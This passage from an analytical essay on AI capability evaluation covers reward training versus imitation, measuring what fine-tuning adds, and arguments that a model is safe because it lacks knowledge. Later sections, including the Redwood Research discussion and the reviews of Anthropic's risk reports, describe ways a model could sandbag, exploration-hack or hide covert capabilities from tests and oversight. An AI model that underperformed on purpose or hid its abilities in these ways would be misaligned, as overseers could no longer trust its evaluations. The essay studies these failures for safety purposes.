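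Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights overtook its trained version and led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. To check that the base models were not just guessing, the researchers examined 25 difficult problems that one of them had solved, and found that it had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24. Training on a stronger model's demonstrations, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

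How much this proves depends on how many attempts it is reasonable to allow. Yue and colleagues recognise that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they argue that 128 or 1,024 are practical. That is fair for a mathematics problem, but an intruder on a company network would probably be noticed long before the thousandth attempt. For a task like that, an ability the model shows once in a thousand runs is of little use until training makes it reliable.

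In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) replied that the finding does not apply to agents that use tools. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to search for information, once by reward and once by imitation, on the same 200 problems. The table shows how many of the 100 test problems of each kind each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

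| Kind of problem | Before training | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training expanded what the agent could do when one search depended on another, while imitation reduced it. Too few problems changed to be sure of the first claim. The reward-trained agent gained five problems and lost one, and if each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The difference between reward training and imitation is harder to attribute to chance, because reward training did better on nine problems and imitation on one. But the researchers built the demonstrations from a dataset's annotations, and better demonstrations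 might have taught the model more. After imitation, the model also solved slightly more of the full 300 problems than before, 247 compared with 243.

Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents in November 2026 and also looked for what training had changed. In two settings, a coding task and a simple game, they could score each action separately. The trained agent chose a better action than the base model in only 46.8% of situations in the coding task and 42.8% in the game. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained agent completed the coding task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Training seems to have taught these agents to recover from mistakes, a general habit that a search for hazardous concepts would not detect.

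They also found that the base model assigned reasonable probability to most of the trained agent's individual actions, but not to its complete runs. This can happen because small differences at each step multiply over a long run. If training raises the chance of each suitable action from 90% to 98%, the chance of taking 50 in a row rises from about 0.5% to 36%, even though each action was already likely.

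### Learning to combine known skills

A more controlled way to settle the dispute is to teach a model two skills separately, then test whether reward training can teach it to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, so the combinations could not have appeared in any model's earlier training. After a model had learned functions f and g, reward training taught it to apply one to the result of the other. It could then handle longer chains than any in its training. It could also combine skills in a different task if it already had the separate skills for that task. Training on the same data by predicting the next token had none of these effects.

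In a post about the work, Yuan, Chen and colleagues add that reward training on the single functions alone made the models excellent at those functions but did not teach them to combine any. *OMEGA* (2025) reports much the same for mathematics, where models trained by reward on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both.

Researchers disagree about whether a model needs to have seen parts combined before reward training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned from demonstrations of two-part problems improved greatly when rewarded for solving problems with three to five parts. Models that had learned only the parts did not improve. The paper acknowledges that this result is in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that Yuan's models already solved some two-part problems by luck, which gave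 the rewards something to strengthen, while the models in *Select and Improve* that had learned only the parts almost never solved a three-part problem.

Models seem to learn longer combinations of steps more easily once they can combine two. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems raised a small model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. The structure of the problem also matters. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on a number puzzle and found that they mastered solutions with evenly sized parts earlier than long, lopsided chains, some of which stayed fragile.

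*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides the strongest evidence that reward training can build new strategies. It used an artificial setting in which the researchers knew everything the model had learned before reward training. It reports that the reward-trained model solved new problems that the original rarely solved, even when the original had far more attempts. Fine-tuning the original on its own successful answers helped at first and then stopped helping.

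These results narrow the dispute to whether assembling existing skills counts as a new ability. Both sides can accept that the separate skills come mostly from earlier training. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the outcome depends on how close the model already is to solving the task. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) adds that early training can narrow the range of problems a model solves, while longer training can widen it.

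The transfer that Yuan and colleagues found may matter more for dangerous tasks than the definition does. If it also happens outside toy problems, an attacker could teach a model to combine skills on harmless tasks, without any examples of the dangerous combination. The model would still need the separate skills, and so far the evidence comes from much simpler problems than a laboratory procedure or a network attack.

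### Measuring what training added

A developer does not always need to know whether training revealed an ability or taught it. If attackers can download the weights, the developer needs to know how many resources the training would take. The distinction matters more when people can use the model only through a company's service, or when the developer suspects sandbagging. The type of training does not show which happened, because demonstrations and rewards can each reveal an ability or teach one, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues.

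The amount of fine-tuning data is a better guide to whether a model already had an ability. One demonstration of a capture-the-flag exercise cannot contain most of what a model needs to solve dozens of others, so a large improvement after training on it suggests that the model already had most of the ability. By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens of biology text, which suggests that the fine-tuning had to supply the facts.

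Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a formula. For each training example i, they record the model's penalty ℓ just before it learns from that example. They then subtract the trained model's average penalty on new examples, ℓ_final, and add up the differences:

E = Σ (ℓ_i − ℓ_final)

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and each model's penalty falls from 2 to 0.5. The first model's penalty reaches 0.5 after one example, so E is 1.5. The second model's penalty falls steadily over all 100, so E is about 75. Although both finish with the same score, the second model absorbed about 50 times as much useful information from the training.

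A low E does not prove that the model already had the ability, since one very informative example can rule out many wrong ways of doing a task. Part of E may come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer itself. E also depends on the training method, so testers should keep the method fixed when comparing models. The paper supports these points with mathematics and toy examples, and testers would have to find out what values to expect on long tasks.

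Evaluators should also record how much computing power the training used. A model that makes millions of attempts during training has many chances to discover something, even if nobody shows it an example. An improvement after a few dollars' worth of training is therefore much better evidence that the model already had the ability than the same improvement after a million-dollar run.

Testing whether a skill transfers to new tasks can help rule out memorised answers. If Taylor and colleagues had changed their tic-tac-toe opponent's replies, a model that was repeating one game would have started to lose. Similarly, if a model learns to repair websites and can then attack a network, its knowledge of attacks must have come from somewhere other than the website-repair examples. Failure to transfer is less informative, because a model can have a hidden ability that training on other tasks does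 not bring out, as Oak did.

Testers could also give the same fine-tuning to a comparison model that lacks the relevant knowledge, such as one originally trained on filtered data. If both models improved equally, the fine-tuning probably supplied the ability. If only the model under test improved, it must have started with something the other lacked. The comparison would mean little unless the two models were similar in size and general skill.

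### Where fine-tuning falls short

A model trained on poor demonstrations may never show its full ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked their models by training them on a weaker model's answers, the models outperformed the weaker one but often remained far below their hidden performance, however many answers the researchers used. They point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Good demonstrations will be hardest to find for tasks that no human expert does well. A correct demonstration of a dangerous biological task would also itself be hazardous.

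Training with rewards does not require demonstrations, but the model may never earn a reward. If it completes a long task once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and the model will learn nothing from the other groups. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they tried to use rewards to unlock a model's mathematical ability. The locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that it produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

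Researchers can start with shorter tasks, give hints, or reward progress along the way. Rewarding progress requires a reliable way to tell a good step from a bad one. Zhu and colleagues could calculate the best move in their game, and rewarding good moves made their agent more dependable when it had few turns. They had no such calculation for a task with ordinary software tools. On that task, two methods that try to assign credit to individual steps did no better than rewarding the final result when the agent had few turns.

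Zhu and colleagues found that reward training helped most when agents were allowed many turns, and that the benefit shrank or reversed when they were allowed few. Testers who cut runs short to save money could therefore wrongly conclude that the training had achieved nothing.

A model might also resist the training, and Taylor and colleagues describe two ways it could do so. It could fail so consistently that there is never a success to reward, or it could perform well only on tasks it recognises as training. They did not test either possibility, and the password-locked models provide no evidence about either, because their creators did not train them to resist.

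Fine-tuning also doesn't show how much a model could gain from better tools or a better scaffold. OpenAI notes that other researchers had improved results with scaffolds that track an agent's progress and divide the work among several copies of a model, and that specialised security software might also have helped.

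## Whether missing knowledge shows that a capability is missing

Fine-tuning a model on a long dangerous task is expensive, and good demonstrations may not exist. It would be convenient if a cheap search for hazardous knowledge could settle the question instead. A developer who looks inside a model for the facts behind a dangerous task and finds none might argue as follows:

1. The task requires certain knowledge.
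2. A model able to do the task would hold that knowledge in its weights.
3. If the model held the knowledge, this test would find it.
4. The test found nothing.

So the model cannot do the task.

The argument is valid because if ability implies stored knowledge, and stored knowledge implies a positive test, then a negative test implies no ability. The first premise supports the second but isn't needed for the conclusion to follow. Doubts about the premises can add up, though. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the last three, the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 70% likely.

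### Knowledge the task requires

For some tasks, general skill cannot make up for a missing fact. Suppose a violin maker's varnish recipe exists only in a private notebook, and each test batch takes a month to dry. A model cannot reproduce the varnish exactly without the recipe, however well it plans, because it cannot try thousands of combinations at a month each.

Most tasks can be done in more than one way, though, and a list of what a task requires usually describes what a human expert would use. AI agents often work differently. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent that gets feedback this often can replace some knowledge with trial and error.

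The developer could respond by testing for the facts behind every route that experts can think of, or for one fact that all the routes share. This is more promising for laboratory work than for computer networks, because materials and time limit the routes available in a laboratory. AISI built Zero Energy without planting a route for attackers to find, so nobody could have listed in advance the facts that an attack on it would need.

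Whether the model needs a fact also depends on the person using the model. CSIS compares a person's expertise, money and equipment to the rungs of a ladder, to which a model can add more. It recommends that an evaluation name the actor, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the human and physical constraints that remain. A chemist who has read the violin maker's notebook may need help only with the calculations, and a model could give that help without ever having seen the recipe.

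### Knowledge the model must store

A model with no search tool, documents or expert to consult can use only the knowledge in its weights and what it can learn from the task. Even a model with a search tool may fail to detect that it needs to look something up. These are the best reasons to think that a capable model would have stored the relevant knowledge.

This is still the weakest premise for most real tasks, because models can use facts that a user supplies, find them by searching or infer them from other knowledge. In its discussion of fine-tuning, Redwood Research also raises the possibility that a model which learns during training how to learn over days might turn out to be able to do so over a month. Such a model could start a long task without the necessary knowledge and acquire it from its own results.

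A developer can defend the premise by limiting the conclusion to what the model can do without tools, documents or expert help. That narrower claim is useful if people can use the model only through a company's service, where the company chooses the tools, but it is of little use for an open-weight model, whose users can choose their own.

### A test that would have found it

Testers have good reason to trust a null result from a method that has worked before. If a probe has found the varnish recipe in every comparable model trained on the notebook but doesn't find it in a new model, the new model probably doesn't contain the recipe.

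A null result may only reflect a poor choice of probe. On an unlearned copy of Zephyr-7B, one probe did little better than chance while another recovered much more of the same knowledge. A developer can best address this by trying several methods and showing that they succeed on models known to have the facts.

This takes many models. By the same rule that applies to monitors of agents, a developer whose test succeeds on five models out of five can be 95% confident only that its detection rate is at least 55%. To be as confident that the rate is at least 95%, the developer needs 59 successes without a miss, and no developer has 59 comparable frontier models. Testing many facts in a few models is easier, but those results are not independent, since a probe that works for one fact in a model may well work for the others.

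Researchers could make extra comparison models by training the knowledge into models that lack it. Redwood Research raises a concern about a similar method, the use of password-locked models: a model that came to underperform on its own might do so through a different mechanism. Likewise, a fact that researchers recently added might be easier to find than one a model learned in pretraining. Redwood Research thinks a few varied examples would largely address its concern, and adding the fact in several different ways would probably help with this one.

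### What counts as finding nothing

Saying that a test found nothing usually means that the score was not clearly better than chance, which depends on the size of the test.

Suppose a probe answers 33 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. Guessing would average 25, with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so many testers would attribute the difference to chance. If the probe answers 132 out of 400 correctly, its accuracy is the same, but its score is 3.7 standard deviations above chance. The developer should decide beforehand how weak a signal would matter and make the test large enough to detect it. Even a large test can mislead if testers look only at the average, because the task may require only one of the 400 facts tested, and a model that has stored only that fact will score close to chance.

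### From knowledge found to capability present

Finding the knowledge that a task requires in a model does not show that the model can do the task, although people sometimes make this inference. The task may require much more than knowledge. Sinha and colleagues gave Qwen3 models every number and the complete plan, and the models still failed to keep an accurate running total. A probe may also find a fact that the model does not use.

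The argument is much stronger when the developer knows that the model lacks only this knowledge. Suppose a model fails a task from memory but completes it whenever testers supply one document. If a later version can recall the document's contents, it can probably do the task unaided.

A developer who finds the knowledge can also act on that finding without concluding that the model has the capability. The finding is a good reason to test the model on the full task sooner, or to apply safeguards while waiting for the result.

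### When a null result has force

The varnish example meets all the conditions for a convincing null result. The recipe is a true bottleneck, nobody can look it up, and the model cannot derive it by experiment in any reasonable time. The test has also found the recipe in comparable models that had read it. If someone posted the notebook online, a model with a search tool would no longer need to have stored the recipe. If a laboratory could analyse a scraping of old varnish, the model might work out the ingredients from the results.

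To check whether a missing fact is what stops a model from completing a task, testers can give it the fact. If the model still fails, that failure is better evidence that it lacks the capability than the missing fact was.

If this check shows that a model succeeds once it has the fact, the model would become dangerous as soon as the fact leaked, and the developer's safety case would then fail. Null results about knowledge are therefore most convincing in the cases where a developer has the least reason to rely on them for long.

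### An example with invented numbers

Few real cases meet all these conditions, so a null result makes more sense as evidence that changes a probability. The numbers in this example are invented.

A developer starts with a 30% chance that a model can do a dangerous task. An internal test finds nothing in 50% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones. An attempt to fine-tune the model to do the task fails for 10% of capable models and 98% of incapable ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is capable after a result R:

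P(capable | R) = 0.3 × P(R | capable) / (0.3 × P(R | capable) + 0.7 × P(R | incapable))

The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models, of which 300 are capable and 700 are not.

| Result | Capable models | Incapable models | Chance that a model with this result is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test finds nothing | 150 | 630 | 19% |
| Internal test finds the knowledge | 150 | 70 | 68% |
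| Fine-tuning attempt fails | 30 | 686 | 4% |
| Internal test finds nothing and fine-tuning fails, if independent | 15 | 617 | 2% |

The null internal test lowers the chance that the model has the capability only from 30% to 19%, because half of capable models also produce a null result. For the test to lower the chance to 4% on its own, only about 9% of capable models could produce a null result.

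Finding the knowledge raises the chance that the model is capable to 68%, but only because this example assumes that the test rarely finds it in incapable models. Many hazardous facts are widely known, as the high scores on WMDP suggest. If the test found the knowledge in half of the incapable models too, the chance would stay at 30% whatever the result.

### What a failed fine-tuning attempt assumes

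The 4% figure depends on fine-tuning working for nine out of ten capable models. Redwood Research explains what would have to be true for a failed fine-tuning attempt to be such strong evidence that a capability is missing. It defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how dangerous a model will be in a particular setting. A test score alone is typically only a lower bound, and elicitation is supposed to close the gap between the two.

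Part of the gap comes from human attackers, and a developer can compare the testers' skill and labour with theirs. In Redwood Research's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for terrorists acting alone. But no team can stand in for the entire research community, which may find much better ways to use an open-weight model after its release. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve.

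The rest of the gap comes from the model, which might do something in use that it did not do in the test. To rule this out by fine-tuning, a developer has to assume that a model which underperforms on the test would also underperform on the training tasks, and that the training penalises this enough to remove it.

Redwood Research shows that the assumption about training tasks can easily fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the others. If the model sandbags on only one of the tested tasks, the training may not affect the sandbagging. Training on that task would avoid this problem but might teach the model to do it. A model that can tell its own writing from a demonstrator's might also imitate the demonstrations during training, then underperform again when it writes its own answers.

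The training signal can fail without any deception. Human demonstrators may be worse at the task than the model, or use methods that don't suit the model, so that imitating them lowers its performance. Human graders may not recognise the model's best work.

Even a good training signal may not remove the underperformance. Demonstrations are expensive, so the developer may have too few. If the model underperforms only rarely, correcting it barely reduces the average penalty. The developer may also be unable to directly train an ability to learn over a month, if the model acquired it by generalising from shorter tasks.

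A model could also resist reward training by avoiding promising strategies, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research thinks this may often be easy to counter, because a person can name a strategy and tell the model to try it. It also expects that removing simple sandbagging would take few examples, as removing refusals does. It considers how well elicitation works to be a messy empirical question.

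### When fine-tuning cannot reach the task

These assumptions are hardest to meet for long tasks, where successes and demonstrations are scarce. If fine-tuning could not get any model to do the task, capable models would fail as often as incapable ones, and a failed attempt would leave the chance unchanged at 30%.

The developer usually will not know whether the training could have worked. If the odds are even, the share of capable models that fail is halfway between 10% and 98%, or 54%, and the chance that the model is capable falls only to 19%. An attempt that might have cost millions of dollars would then be about as informative as the null internal test. Even a one-in-five chance that the training could not have worked raises the chance that the model is capable from 4% to 11%.

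The table's figure of 2% for both results also assumes that the two tests miss capable models independently, but they may well miss the same ones. If the developer built the probe and the fine-tuning data from the same short, harmless tasks, both tests could miss a skill that matters only late in a long task. A model that hides only one ability could also evade both, as Oak evaded probes and training on other tasks.

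Suppose fine-tuning fails for 18% of the capable models that the internal test missed and 2% of those it detected. The average failure rate is still 10%, but both tests now miss 27 capable models instead of 15. If the results for incapable models are unchanged, a model with both negative results has a 4% chance of being capable, the same as after the failed fine-tuning alone, so the internal test has added no information. A developer would learn more from two tests with different weaknesses, such as a probe for stored facts and a fine-tuning attempt on whole tasks designed by a separate team.

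### Published arguments from inability

When developers publish arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable, they rely mainly on what the model does in tests and in use, rather than on facts it lacks. Anthropic (2025) made such an argument about Claude Opus 4 in a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes by itself. The company drew on capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring data and experience with similar models. It found this evidence strongly reassuring about harms that require long, highly reliable execution without detection, but less reassuring about other harms. The distinction makes sense, since a model has fewer chances to make a mistake in a quick act of sabotage. METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), also judged the risk low, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities.

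An argument that a model lacks a capability needs evidence that the model was trying. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

By early 2026, the tests were becoming too easy to support a claim of inability. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. The model had already reached the top of most relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence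 about the overall risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources on what agents can do. Using missing reports of success this way resembles the argument from missing knowledge, and it depends on a similar premise, that success would have become public. This is fairly plausible for a widely used model, since a company that had automated a whole field of research would find it hard to hide. It would be much less plausible for a model that only its developer could use.

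The same difficulty arose with Claude Mythos 5, which METR (2026) tested on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread complicated instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. These failures are more useful than a null result because they suggest what is stopping the model, but they do not show how much training or what changes to the scaffold would correct them.

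In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had become less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

For risks from misalignment, a model's inability also supports the claim that Anthropic would notice if something were wrong. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined whether Claude Mythos Preview could reason opaquely, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Several of the report's other claims depend on this one. Anthropic had not observed severe hidden misalignment, but that is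 reassuring only if a model could not have hidden it. An argument from missing knowledge similarly depends on the premise that a test would have found the knowledge if the model had it. The report lists the possibility that its claim about covert capabilities is wrong among its limitations.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's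 internal version of the report, so METR's best guess is weaker support than a full investigation would have provided.

METR had much more access for a separate review of the risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had introduced a newer model, Mythos 5.1, before the review appeared, so a reassurance based on the limits of the July models was already out of date.
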